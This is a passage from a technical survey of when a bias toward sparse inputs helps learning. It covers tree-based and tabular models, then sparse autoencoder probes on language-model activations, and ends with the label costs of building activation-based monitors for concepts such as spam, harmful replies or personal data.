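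Grinsztajn and colleagues compared three tree-based models with four neural networks. The tree-based models were a random forest and two forms of gradient boosting, including the widely used XGBoost. Gradient boosting adds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The networks were a plain fully connected network, a ResNet (here a fully connected network with shortcuts between layers), and two transformers, FT-Transformer and SAINT. The researchers tried about 400 settings for each model on each dataset. The tree-based models were more accurate on average, no matter how many of those settings the comparison included.

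For the tests on irrelevant inputs, they used only classification tasks with purely numerical inputs. Their list contains 15 such datasets, with 5 to 54 inputs each. They ranked the inputs by importance to a random forest and removed them starting with the least important. Removing up to half of the inputs had little effect on the accuracy of boosted trees. Trees trained only on the removed inputs performed poorly, so most of these inputs were uninformative rather than duplicates of better ones.

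Removing inputs narrowed the gap between the ResNet and the other models, and adding columns of independent Gaussian noise widened it. A random forest chose which inputs to keep. Any bias from this choice should favour the tree-based models, which makes the ResNet's relative gain from removing inputs more convincing.

Trees tolerate noise columns because a noise column affects a tree only if a split on it looks better, by chance, than the best split on a useful column. The largest chance effect among many noise columns grows slowly with their number, for the same reason that the number of samples a sparse learner needs grows only with log d. Trees tolerate noise columns less well for targets like parities, where no single column looks useful at first.

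FT-Transformer was also more robust to noise columns than the ResNet. It first turns each column into a separate vector, so each column becomes a position that attention can select. This breaks rotation invariance and resembles the setting of the logarithmic bound for attention heads. Grinsztajn and colleagues note that very different ways of embedding single columns all seem to improve networks, and suggest that breaking the invariance is a key reason.

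### What the rotation test isolates

Randomly rotating the inputs reversed the ranking, so the networks beat the trees and the ResNet beat FT-Transformer. The ResNet's accuracy stayed about the same, as the invariance proof predicts, while the other models became less accurate. Their accuracy fell less when Grinsztajn and colleagues removed the least important half of the inputs before rotating, which suggests that uninformative inputs cause part of the drop.

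Since rotation preserves all the information, the test shows that trees and FT-Transformer benefit from the original columns, but not that they benefit because few columns are relevant. Suppose the inputs are independent standard Gaussians and the label depends only on whether x₁ is positive. A single split then classifies every example correctly. If a rotation spreads the relevant direction evenly over two columns, the best single split is right only 75% of the time, and with 16 columns this falls to 58%. The tree has to approximate a slanted boundary with many small steps. It would have the same difficulty after rotation if every column were relevant and the label changed at fixed values of each one.

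Two other results from the same study suggest that irrelevant inputs are only part of the explanation. Grinsztajn and colleagues kept the five most important inputs of each dataset and smoothed the training labels by averaging them over nearby examples. Light smoothing made the trees markedly less accurate but barely affected the networks, which suggests that the trees had been learning irregular patterns that the networks missed. They also trained a random forest and a fully connected network, both with default settings, on the two most important inputs of a dataset about electricity prices. The forest reached 85% accuracy and the network 80%, although neither was trained on unimportant inputs.

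The datasets are also probably too large for the linear theory to explain the whole gap. The widest of the 15 tables has 54 inputs and 10,000 training examples, so m is 185. For a noisy linear target with σ = 1, the lower bound on the excess risk of a rotation-invariant learner is then only about 0.005, or half a percent of the variance of the noise-free target. Nonlinear targets can require more examples. A three-input parity, for instance, needs order d² examples under ordinary gradient training, which is about 2,900 for 54 inputs, ignoring constants. With training sets of 50,000 examples, the gap between trees and networks seemed to narrow in most cases, though few datasets were large enough for this comparison.

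The order of the preprocessing steps also matters. Grinsztajn and colleagues transformed each column to have a Gaussian distribution before rotating the data, so even the rotated data benefited from a step that used the original columns. The test therefore establishes that the ResNet is rotation-invariant, but the full procedure, including the preprocessing, is not.

### Newer networks and pretrained tabular models

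The 2022 ranking no longer holds in general. *TabArena* (2025), a continually updated benchmark, compared 16 models on 51 datasets selected from 1,053. Newer networks such as TabM and RealMLP roughly matched or outperformed gradient-boosted trees, as did pretrained models on small datasets. By May 2026 the benchmark also included the pretrained models TabPFN-2.6 and TabICLv2, according to *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026). However, average accuracy on real tables does not measure how well these models ignore irrelevant columns, which requires a separate test.

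A pretrained tabular model is a transformer trained on a very large number of tables, which are synthetic for TabPFN and TabICL. Given a new table, it takes in the labeled rows and the rows to classify, and predicts the missing labels in one pass, without gradient descent or any other change to its weights. Its sample complexity is the number of labeled rows it needs. Because its weights stay fixed, any preference for few inputs comes from its design and the tables used in pretraining.

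Such models are usually designed for a weaker symmetry than rotation invariance. *TabICL* (2025) argues that predictions should ideally not depend on column order. Its model marks each column's position, which breaks this symmetry, so it averages predictions over several column orders to restore the symmetry approximately. A learner with this weaker symmetry can still need only order log d examples.

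In *TabPFN* (2022), which introduced the first such model, adding uninformative columns reduced the accuracy of both TabPFN and fully connected networks, while the accuracy of LightGBM, a gradient-boosting program, stayed relatively constant. Rotating the inputs also harmed TabPFN, but much less than it harmed boosted trees. The paper connects the two results by suggesting that TabPFN was partly rotation-invariant, and proposes pretraining on tables with more uninformative columns.

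A more recent test had a better outcome. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (Hu and Ghelichi, 2026) evaluated TabPFN on generated tables with 1,500 training rows and two informative columns, adding random ones until the tables had 512 columns. TabPFN's ROC-AUC, the probability that it gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, was 0.974 with eight columns and remained high and stable as the tables widened. The two informative columns also received the most attention throughout. Adding up to 128 columns that were nonlinear functions of the informative ones did not reduce the ROC-AUC either.

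A learner that treated all directions alike would probably have done worse. For a noisy linear target with σ = 1 and 1,500 examples, the lower bound for rotation-invariant learners rises from 0.005 with eight inputs to 0.25 with 512. But the test is not demanding for a learner that can exploit sparsity. There are 130,816 possible pairs among 512 columns, and if each wrong pair matches the label half the time, about 27 noise-free examples are enough to eliminate nearly all of them. TabPFN could need far more examples than elimination and still pass. The tables were also synthetic, like those in its pretraining, so the result may not hold for real tables.

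*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) also compares TabICL with XGBoost, a tree-based model, under disturbances other than irrelevant inputs. It reports three tests on 24 datasets, one with corrupted training data and two with transformed inputs. TabICL's mean accuracy was 3.7 and 2.3 percentage points higher than XGBoost's in two of the tests and the same in the third.

### Noise pixels in Fashion-MNIST

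Trees differ from neural networks in many ways besides their treatment of irrelevant inputs. Warmuth and colleagues made a narrower comparison by changing only the first layer of a network. They used Fashion-MNIST, which has 60,000 greyscale training images of clothing in ten classes, each with 784 pixels. The network had two hidden layers of 256 units, and its first layer was either fully connected or spindly.

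Both versions reached 85% accuracy on the original images. Warmuth and colleagues then added 784 noise pixels to each image, with values drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The spindly version still reached 85%, but the fully connected one fell to 71%.

The trained weights help explain the difference. For each input, Warmuth and colleagues took the largest absolute weight to any first-layer unit, and averaged these values separately over the image pixels and the noise pixels. In a third set of runs, they also added ten inputs that revealed the correct class.

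| First layer | Inputs | Image pixels | Noise pixels | Class inputs | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spindly | Image and noise | 0.0182 | 0.0025 | – | 85% |
| Fully connected | Image and noise | 0.0627 | 0.0568 | – | 71% |
| Spindly | Image, noise and class | 0.0057 | 0.0025 | 0.7834 | 100% |
| Fully connected | Image, noise and class | 0.0604 | 0.0584 | 0.4213 | 98% |

When the inputs included noise pixels, the spindly network gave the image pixels about seven times as much weight as the noise pixels, while the fully connected network gave them only 10% more weight than the noise. When the inputs also included the correct class, the spindly network relied almost entirely on the ten class inputs. The fully connected network also gave the class inputs large weights, but its weights on the image and noise pixels barely changed.

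The theorems do not establish whether standard networks can use the correlations in real data, such as those between neighbouring pixels, to separate the image from the noise. The 14-point loss shows that this network, trained by ordinary gradient descent, did not separate them well enough to ignore the noise.

However, this experiment does not measure the logarithmic advantage, because the number of potentially relevant inputs (k) was not small compared with the total (d). Half the inputs were real pixels, so k = 784 and d = 1,568. This makes k log d larger than d, so the formula predicts no gain. The actual gain suggests that the network can do well with a smaller set of pixels, or that the spindly layer filters noise better than the bound guarantees.

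Training time makes the size of the gap harder to interpret. The spindly network took longer to train on the original images, but with noise, the fully connected network reached its 71% only after a much longer training phase. Yet Warmuth and colleagues state that they trained each network for 5,000 passes through the data, with one gradient step per pass, so it is unclear when they measured each accuracy. In the linear problem with σ = 1 and the same 38 examples per input, the stopping time would hardly matter, since the best shrinkage would reduce the error of least squares by less than 3%. But the fully connected network had several times as many weights as training images, so early stopping might have helped it more. Comparing both networks at their best stopping times, over several random starts, would show how much of the gap comes from the first layer.

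### When learning sparse features hurts

A preference for sparse solutions can also reduce accuracy. *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* (Petrini, Cagnetta and colleagues, 2022) compared training fully connected networks in the kernel regime with feature learning, which starts from smaller weights so that the first layer adapts to the data. Feature learning gave a higher test error on three standard image datasets, including Fashion-MNIST.

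"Sparse" here means that the trained network effectively uses few distinct units. Petrini and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Weight decay on all the parameters of such a network has the same effect as an L1 penalty on the outgoing weights when the incoming weights have a fixed length. The best solution then generally needs no more distinct units than there are training examples, even if the network is infinitely wide. Very small starting weights, without any penalty, also led to a number of distinct units on the order of the number of training examples.

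Both training methods are rotation-invariant when the starting weights are rotationally symmetric, so the experiment compares a few learned directions with a broad spread of directions. The result therefore does not imply a preference for few inputs.

The simplest case in which sparsity hurts is a target that is constant on a circle. The output of each ReLU unit has a kink where w·x changes sign, and it takes many units pointing in different directions to cancel these kinks. The sum of eight equal units spaced evenly around the circle varies by about 8% between its lowest and highest values. With 64 units, the variation falls to 0.1%. In the kernel regime, a wide network keeps its units spread over all directions, so its predictions are smoother between the training points than a sparse network's.

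More dimensions make the problem worse, because covering all directions takes many more units. Petrini and colleagues derived how fast the squared error falls with the number of examples when the inputs lie on a sphere in d dimensions and the target is a sufficiently smooth random function with no preferred direction. The error falls as n^(−β), with

β = 2 + 2/(d − 1) in the kernel regime and β = 1 + 3/(d − 1) with feature learning.

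| Input dimension d | β, kernel regime | β, feature learning | Factor by which n must grow to cut the error 100-fold, kernel regime | The same factor, feature learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.75 | 6.3 | 14 |
| Very large | 2 | 1 | 10 | 100 |

For rough targets, both regimes have the same exponent because the roughness limits their accuracy. The derivation isn't a complete proof, but simulations in two, three and five dimensions agreed with it.

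Images plausibly contain smooth directions of this kind. A slight bend or stretch changes many pixels a little but doesn't change what the image shows, so the predictions should also change little. Petrini and colleagues smoothly deformed test images, moving each pixel by about one pixel on average. They divided the resulting change in the network's output by the change from random noise of the same size. This ratio was consistently lower in the kernel regime on all three datasets, so those networks were less sensitive to the deformations relative to noise.

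The measurements support the explanation but don't prove it, since the two regimes may differ in other ways that affect accuracy. Petrini and colleagues also found a benefit of feature learning on images, where the network learned to ignore uninformative pixels near the edges, but the loss of smoothness seems to have outweighed this benefit on these datasets. Earlier work that they cite found that feature learning instead does better when the target depends on a single input.

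Modern image networks do gain from learning features. The best architectures often have no pooling, which combines the outputs at neighbouring positions, and they are not stable under small deformations before training. This is evidence against one possible explanation for the gain, that convolution and pooling make a network insensitive to such deformations from the start. These architectures become more stable as they learn features, whereas fully connected networks become less stable. Petrini and colleagues leave open why the two differ.

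### When a bias towards sparsity pays

Whether such a bias helps depends on the target and the coordinates. In a table, a column such as age has a meaning of its own, and many of the other columns may be irrelevant. A learner that prefers single columns then needs fewer examples, especially if there are few examples per column. On ordinary images, the spindly network matched the fully connected network's accuracy but trained more slowly, which suggests that this preference need not reduce accuracy even there. It reduces accuracy more when the target changes smoothly along many directions and the learner can represent only a few of them. Choosing the bias by validation accuracy avoids having to know in advance which case applies.

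Coordinates can also be convenient for computation without being meaningful. Qiao, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied pretrained tabular models on images in *RoFE*. An image encoder first turned each image into at least 768 numbers, and principal component analysis reduced these to fewer columns, ordered by variance. The tabular model then rescaled every column to the same variance, which made weak components, often mostly noise, as large as strong ones. With 50 labeled images and all 49 possible components, every pair of labeled images was exactly the same distance apart, regardless of class.

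Randomly rotating the components before rescaling them improved the predictions. The rotation gives all columns nearly the same variance, so rescaling hardly changes the distances between images. On 24 image tasks with ten labeled examples per class, rotation raised the average ROC-AUC from 68.0% to 70.1%, matching a simple linear classifier. With 50 examples per class, the average rose from 75.2% to 77.9%, and with all the labeled data, rotation made no difference. Keeping the original components and rescaling them all by a single factor helped little. Qiao and colleagues explain that rotation also turns the differences in variance into correlations between columns, which the tabular model can use.

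## Experiments with classifiers on language-model activations

At every layer, a language model represents each token as a list of several thousand activations. A single activation usually has no clear meaning, so a concept such as spam may depend on nearly all of them. Researchers have tried to convert activations into new coordinates that each stand for one concept. If the conversion worked well, a concept would become a sparse target, and a classifier could learn it from few labels. Most experiments since 2025 have found that the conversion reduces the number of labels needed only slightly or not at all.

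### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a concept. It is usually logistic regression with an L2 penalty. The language model does not change, so the labels only have to determine the probe's d weights and its threshold. A dense probe uses all the activations.

The first sparse probes used raw activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gurnee and colleagues limited probes to k activations in 2023 and, with k = 1, identified single units that responded to one concept. Probing a single unit works only if the concept has its own unit, because in superposition a concept has a direction that involves many units.

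A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, which researchers train to find such directions without labels. From an activation vector a, it computes

f = σ(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc) and â = W_dec f + b_dec,

where the entries of f are the latents, σ sets negative values to zero, and â is a reconstruction of a. Training reduces the squared difference between a and â while keeping most latents at zero, either with an L1 penalty on f or by keeping only the largest few. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one latent contributes to the reconstruction, and together the columns form the dictionary.

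Suppose that activations are sums of concept directions, a = c₁v₁ + … + c_N v_N, with most of the coefficients equal to zero, and that a text contains the first concept when c₁ is positive. The direction v₁ may have 4,096 nonzero entries, which makes the concept a dense target for a probe on raw activations. If one latent of an SAE tracks c₁, the same label depends on a single input. An SAE with 65,536 latents has 16 times as many inputs as the original vector, but the number of labeled examples a sparse learner needs grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs. The SAE learns the direction from unlabeled activations, which are easy to collect, so the probe doesn't have to learn it from labeled examples.

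### How many labels the theory predicts

The finite-class bound gives a number for the ideal case, in which one latent classifies every text correctly. Let the learner choose one of 65,536 latents and predict that the concept is present whenever that latent exceeds a fixed threshold. There are then 65,536 rules, and ln|H| is 11.09. With ε = δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is 3.00, so the bound is

(11.09 + 3.00)/0.05 ≈ 282 examples.

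For a linear classifier on 4,096 activations, the worst-case lower bound is of order d/ε, or about 80,000 training examples before constants, which is nearly 300 times as many.

Both figures are guarantees. Learning from an easy distribution of texts may take far fewer than 282 examples. The 80,000 figure is for the worst case, and the activations of real language models may be much easier to learn from.

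A rough forecast for the ideal case is much lower than 282. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) used an SAE with 16,384 latents, of which 408 were active on average. If all latents were independent and equally common, and the right one was active on every positive example, one positive example would leave about 408 candidates, two would leave about ten, and three would leave 0.25. Real latents are not independent, and some are active on nearly every text, so the learner also needs negative examples to rule those out. Still, if SAEs work as intended, their advantage should be clearest with only a few labels.

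The forecast also depends on how many latents represent a concept. If a text contains the concept whenever any of 16 latents is active, there are C(65,536, 16) possible rules, and the finite-class bound rises to about 3,000 examples.

### Sparse and dense probes on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE probes have such an advantage. They collected 113 datasets with two classes each. Some tasks were as simple as detecting the phrase "living room", while others required determining whether a headline had appeared on a front page or whether one sentence implied another. They used the last token's activations at layer 20 of the language model Gemma-2-9B, and repeated the core tests on Llama-3.1-8B. For Gemma they used existing SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and one million latents.

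Each SAE probe was a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, fitted to the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between positive and negative training examples. The five baselines, which used the raw activations, were logistic regression with an L2 penalty, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, XGBoost and small neural networks.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes to five baseline methods improved performance. For each dataset, they picked the method with the best ROC-AUC on validation data and recorded its score on test data, once with the baselines alone and once with SAE probes included. With up to 1,024 training examples, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score was slightly lower than with the baselines alone.

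They had expected SAE probes to help more under difficult conditions, and tested four kinds.

| Condition | What varied | Comparison | Average result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples, in 20 steps | Best validated method, with and without SAE probes | No meaningful gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | Best validated method, with and without SAE probes | No meaningful gain at any ratio |
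| Label noise | 0% to 50% of training labels corrupted | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No meaningful gain at any noise level |
| Covariate shift | Altered test texts for eight tasks, such as translations | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Often worse |

The scarce-data result is the most relevant to the prediction. Validation is unreliable with so few examples, and with three or fewer, the procedure had to validate on the training data. Many methods then had perfect validation scores, and Kantamneni and colleagues broke ties in favour of SAE probes. The procedure therefore mostly chose SAE probes at the smallest sizes, but still did no better than the baselines. Selection alone does not explain the failure, because the best SAE probe also had a lower average test score than the best baseline when the researchers compared them directly.

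An earlier two-week research sprint by some of the same researchers had been more favourable to SAE probes, finding advantages on very small training sets and on mislabeled data. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* explains what changed. SAE probes had done better on some noisy datasets when the researchers compared the highest test scores. When the researchers chose between methods by validation score, they could not reliably identify the better one, so the earlier advantage was probably due to chance. They also introduced a stronger baseline for probes that take a whole text as input.

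That baseline matters because a concept may appear anywhere in a text, while the main experiments used only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues also built SAE probes from each latent's maximum over all tokens. These beat the last-token baseline on 19.6% of datasets, compared with 2.2% for last-token SAE probes. The researchers then trained a dense probe with learned attention weights over the tokens. When last-token and whole-text probes were available for both the SAE and the baseline, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. The paper describes a sample of 60 datasets, but the three percentages match 9, 1 and 4 datasets out of 46. Either way, the apparent advantage of pooling and its later decline depend on only a few datasets.

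Other researchers have reported better results for SAE probes, including Gallifant and colleagues (2025), who pooled over tokens and used the entire dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, notes that these results need not contradict those of Kantamneni and colleagues, because the studies differ in their pooling, latents, classifiers and baselines. Goodfire's *Rakuten SAE probes for PII detection* also objects that most evaluations use clean labels and similar training and test data, though Kantamneni and colleagues varied both.

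One of their case studies does show the robustness to wrong labels that a sparse rule should have. The CoLA dataset labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. Three large language models were used to relabel 1,000 of its sentences, and the majority label differed from the original for 25% of them. Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on the original labels and tested them against the majority labels. On the disputed sentences, a single latent was the most accurate, followed by an SAE probe with 128 latents and then logistic regression. A rule based on one latent has little freedom to fit wrong labels. But all three had about the same accuracy over the whole test set, so the single latent must have done worse than the others on the undisputed sentences.

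Better SAEs have not changed these results much. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 and found a slight upward trend that was not statistically significant. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports clear gains for a new design on a different benchmark, SAEBench, but only marginal gains over other SAEs on the 113 datasets.

### Single latents and very few positive examples

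The simplest prediction is that one latent is enough, which an SAE probe with 128 latents tests only weakly. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested single latents on a more abstract concept, whether a question can be answered from the given text. They searched an SAE with about 131,000 latents using 2,000 labeled examples from SQuAD, a collection of passages with questions. At layer 31 of Gemma 2, the best latents had an accuracy of about 0.8 on SQuAD, compared with 0.9 for a dense probe.

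This gap probably arose because the dictionary contained no latent as accurate as the dense probe, rather than because there were too few labels. With 2,000 examples, Hoeffding's inequality implies that at any one fixed threshold, with 95% probability, the measured accuracy of every latent is within about six percentage points of its true accuracy. A latent as accurate as the dense probe should therefore have scored well above 0.8.

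Results on other types of question varied widely for both methods. The dense probe did poorly on questions about celebrities, where a few of the latents did well. The latents found with SQuAD did poorly on yes/no questions from the BoolQ dataset. Heindrich and colleagues then searched layer 20 using data from other domains and found good latents for several of those domains, but the SQuAD labels had not selected these latents. More SQuAD labels would not necessarily solve this problem, because they cannot distinguish two latents that agree on every SQuAD question and differ only on equations.

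Kantamneni and colleagues found that a latent for mentions of living rooms detected the phrase almost perfectly in English text, with a ROC-AUC of 0.999. When they translated the test texts into French, its ROC-AUC fell to 0.64 because the latent did not activate on the French phrase.

Tyagi and Heimersheim studied cases where positive examples are rare but negative ones are plentiful. They trained dense, SAE and attention probes, among others, to detect spam emails from Gemma-2-9B's activations and dishonest answers from Llama-3.3-70B's. With one to ten positive examples, adding many negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty) improved the average ROC-AUC of the five best probes by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty, compared with balanced training sets. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the gains fell to 0.000 and 0.007.

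Extra negatives can help any probe by showing how activations vary when the concept is absent, so their benefit isn't evidence for a bias towards sparsity. Spam is also an easy concept for these models, and Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only emails that the language model classified correctly. On text messages instead of emails, extra negatives raised average ROC-AUC by only 0.012 and reduced the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate.

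*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report by the developers of a set of SAEs, gives a more favourable result for classifying toxic text. Selecting latents with only 10% of the labeled data preserved about 99% of the classifier's performance. This suggests that a small sample can identify useful latents, but a dense probe might retain just as much of its performance with 10% of the data. Only a comparison of the two methods at each sample size could show whether using the SAE reduces the number of labels needed.

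### Why dense probes may need few labels

Part of the explanation may be that dense probes need far fewer labels than the worst-case bound suggests. In Tyagi and Heimersheim's spam experiments, larger Qwen3 models tended to need fewer positive examples, with some exceptions. Larger models have more activations per token, so they should have needed more examples if the number of activations determined the number of labels required.

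Activations vary more in some directions than in others. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that, in an experiment on reasoning, 128 principal components captured 52.7% of the variance in vectors with 10,752 entries. This is partly because each vector combined the activations of three tokens, which made some of its entries redundant. For comparison, the first 128 components would capture 55% of the variance if the variance of the j-th component were proportional to 1/j.

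With such a distribution, an L2 penalty reduces the effective number of weights that the labels have to determine. In linear regression, the penalty multiplies the estimate along a component with variance λ by λ/(λ + τ), where τ depends on the strength of the penalty. The effective number of weights is the sum of these factors. With 4,096 components, the variance of the jth proportional to 1/j, and τ equal to a hundredth of the largest variance, the sum is about 370. However, the penalty greatly shrinks the estimate of a concept that lies along a low-variance direction. In this example, the thousandth component keeps only 9% of its estimate.

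*Optimal Representation Size* (2026) reports experiments with sentiment probes on activations from the Pythia language models. The variances of these activations roughly followed a power law. The researchers trained the probes on the top principal components and used validation data to choose how many to keep. When labels were scarce, models with longer pretraining benefited from keeping fewer components. Corrupting some of the labels also lowered the best number of components. These components were directions of high variance, not the latents of a sparse dictionary.

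A dense probe may also benefit from a wide margin between the two classes, as Ng argued for support vector machines. The perceptron, an early linear classifier, shows how a wide margin can make the number of activations irrelevant. It starts with w = 0 and adds y·x to w after each mistake, where y is the label, +1 or −1. Suppose that every input has length at most R, and that a unit vector w* satisfies y(w*·x) ≥ γ on every example. Each mistake then raises w·w* by at least γ and raises the squared length of w by at most R². After M mistakes,

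Mγ ≤ w·w* ≤ ‖w‖ ≤ R√M,

so M is at most (R/γ)², whatever the number of inputs. If the perceptron goes through n random examples once, and we pick one of its successive classifiers at random, the expected error is at most (R/γ)²/n. Logistic regression with an L2 penalty also favours wide margins, because it prefers small weights that still separate the classes.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark of artificial activations, gives plausible values for R and γ. Its activation vectors have an average length of 28, to match a small Pythia model, and an active feature has a typical strength of 4 to 5. If the boundary lies halfway between the feature being absent and present, γ is about 2.25 and (R/γ)² is about 155. An expected error of 5% would then take about 3,100 examples, whether the vectors have 768 activations or 4,096. This estimate is rough because other active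 features overlap with the one of interest and would push about 1% of examples across the boundary. Such margins also still need to be measured in real models.

### Why latents may fall short

A probe on an SAE's latents cannot recover information that the latents fail to represent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured this loss in artificial data with known features. They placed 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with correlations and hierarchies like those expected in language, and trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on 200 million samples. They scored each latent as a detector of the feature it matched best, using F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases detected. The best SAEs had an average F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for supervised probes.

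Labels were abundant in this comparison, so the gap reflects the quality of the latents, not a shortage of examples. Part of the gap may come from counting a latent as active at any value above zero, whereas a trained probe could choose a better threshold. The data also satisfied the main assumption behind SAEs, that activations are sums of feature directions. Real activations may satisfy it less well.

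Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, traced the loss in performance to the dictionary learned by the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Using artificial data, they replaced the SAE's encoder with an iterative method that searches for the best sparse combination for each input. With the true dictionary, this method recovered the features almost perfectly, even in combinations absent from the training data. It did not close the gap when it used the SAE's dictionary, because many of the learned directions were substantially wrong. The paper refers to a corrigendum, so its exact scores may be unreliable.

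Barin-Pacela and colleagues also argue that linear probes have limits under superposition. With a million possible concepts and 100 active at once, their formulas imply that recovering all the concepts requires about 920 dimensions with a nonlinear method and about 20,000 with a linear one, ignoring constants. A typical layer has a few thousand dimensions. But a probe only has to detect one concept, so it can succeed even when linear recovery of all of them would fail.

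Latents can also represent a concept incompletely. In feature absorption, a latent for a general concept stays inactive when a more specific latent covers the case. For example, a latent for animals might not activate on texts about dogs, and a probe that uses only that latent would miss those texts however many labels it was trained on. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues list absorption among the flaws of current SAEs, along with small latent values that seem to have no clear interpretation.

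A dictionary may retain information but split it over many latents. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) distinguishes this splitting from loss of information in a model that predicts protein structure. In the model's main part, the best single latent for helices had an F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.85 for a probe on the raw activations. For strands, the scores were 0.51 and 0.82. But a probe on all the latents together recovered about 97% of the raw probe's F1, so the single latents did badly mainly because the information was spread out. In the model's later diffusion part, a probe on all the latents recovered about 82%, which suggests a larger loss.

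The same seems to happen in language models. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports an average ROC-AUC on the 113 tasks of 0.791 with one latent and 0.859 with five, for one of its SAE designs trained on activations of Gemma-2-2B. Kantamneni and colleagues likewise found, in tests with up to 512 latents, that classification improved on almost every task as they added more. The best single latent for places in Italy had a ROC-AUC of 0.989. The best one for headlines from the Obama presidency had a ROC-AUC of only 0.782, and it responded to strings of numbers. There is no obvious reason for the headline task to match one concept in the dictionary.

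Splitting a concept across many latents can remove most of the predicted saving in training examples. If a concept needs 128 of 16,384 latents, k log(d/k) is about 620, which is more than the 370 effective weights of the dense probe in the power-law example. Both numbers omit constants and depend on assumptions about the data, but they make it plausible that a sparse probe would have no advantage even if the dictionary lost no information.

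A direct test would train classifiers on varying numbers of labeled examples, using the activations of a network whose true features are known. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest using models trained on board games. They caution that even the true features might give only a mild advantage over ordinary probes.

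## Detecting a concept from few labels in practice

Companies that deploy language models want to detect behaviours such as deception or requests for help with an attack. Most of these are rare, so positive examples are scarce even when text is plentiful. Checkervarty (2026) notes in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* that labelled conversations are scarce for the concepts people most want to monitor. The number of positive examples a probe needs can therefore determine whether monitoring a concept is practical.

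### The cost of rare positives

If one text in 10,000 contains a concept, a random sample needs about a million texts to include 100 positives. At 30 seconds per text, labeling them takes about 8,300 hours, or four years of full-time work. A probe that needs only ten positives reduces this to five months. A more sample-efficient method can also learn rarer concepts from the same number of labels. With 100,000 labels, reducing the required positives from 100 to ten makes it possible to learn concepts that occur in one text in 10,000 rather than one in 1,000.

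However, finding rare positives by random sampling takes many labels. Suppose one text in 10,000 is positive, and a keyword filter flags 80% of the positives and 1% of all other texts. About one flagged text in 126 is positive, so finding 100 positives takes about 12,600 labels, compared with a million under random sampling. But the flagged sample contains none of the positives that the filter misses, so a probe trained on it may miss similar texts.

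Testing a monitor also takes labels, and a bias towards sparsity does not reduce how many are needed. If a monitor catches 45 of 50 positive test texts, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 79% to 96%. Measuring the false-alarm rate takes even larger tests. If one text in 10,000 is positive, a monitor that catches 90% of positives and wrongly flags 1% of the rest raises about 111 false alarms for every positive it catches. Negative texts are easy to find, but showing with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 of them without a single false alarm.

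### Synthetic examples

A language model can write as many positive examples as a researcher wants, but a probe trained on these artificial texts may not work on real ones.

Checkervarty measured how many synthetic conversations a probe needs to detect each of three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could lead to someone being injured, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Four language models wrote the training conversations. Each probe used activations from Gemma-3-27B and was trained on 10 to 590 conversations, half of them positive. Each of the fourteen test sets contained one kind of conversation, such as replies that contradict a document the user supplied.

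| | High-stakes situation | Harmful reply | Instruction followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic examples at which ROC-AUC levels off | 110–170 | 110–350 for three of four generators | 350 or more |
| Examples of a single kind that give half the improvement on that kind | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| ROC-AUC on other kinds after training on one kind, synthetic data | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| The same, real data | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.59 |

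Within a single kind of conversation, the three concepts needed similar numbers of examples, but they differed in how well a probe trained on one kind of conversation worked on the others. Following instructions behaves like several separate concepts, each needing its own examples. The number of labels needed therefore depended mostly on how many distinct patterns the concept covers, even though the probe could use thousands of activations.

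For these figures, the prompts used to generate the synthetic training data described the kinds of conversation in the test sets. When the prompts contained only the concept's definition and one example, instruction probes reached an average ROC-AUC of 0.71 with 590 conversations. The same type of probe reached 0.98 when trained on data from the test distributions, so most of the shortfall came from the synthetic data. The experiment also used 290 to 1,908 real labeled conversations per concept to decide when to stop training, so someone with only synthetic data might get worse results.

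### Personal data at Rakuten

*Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, a study by the company Goodfire, gives one of the most favourable results for sparse features under this kind of shift. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents. To protect users' privacy, the researchers trained the probes only on synthetic messages and then tested them on real ones in English and Japanese. The probes classified each token using activations from Llama 3.1 8B, and the SAE had 32,768 latents.

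Rakuten deployed SAE probes to detect personal data in messages. On production data, these probes found a larger share of the personal data than probes on raw activations, including attention probes. Their performance also fell less from synthetic to real messages.

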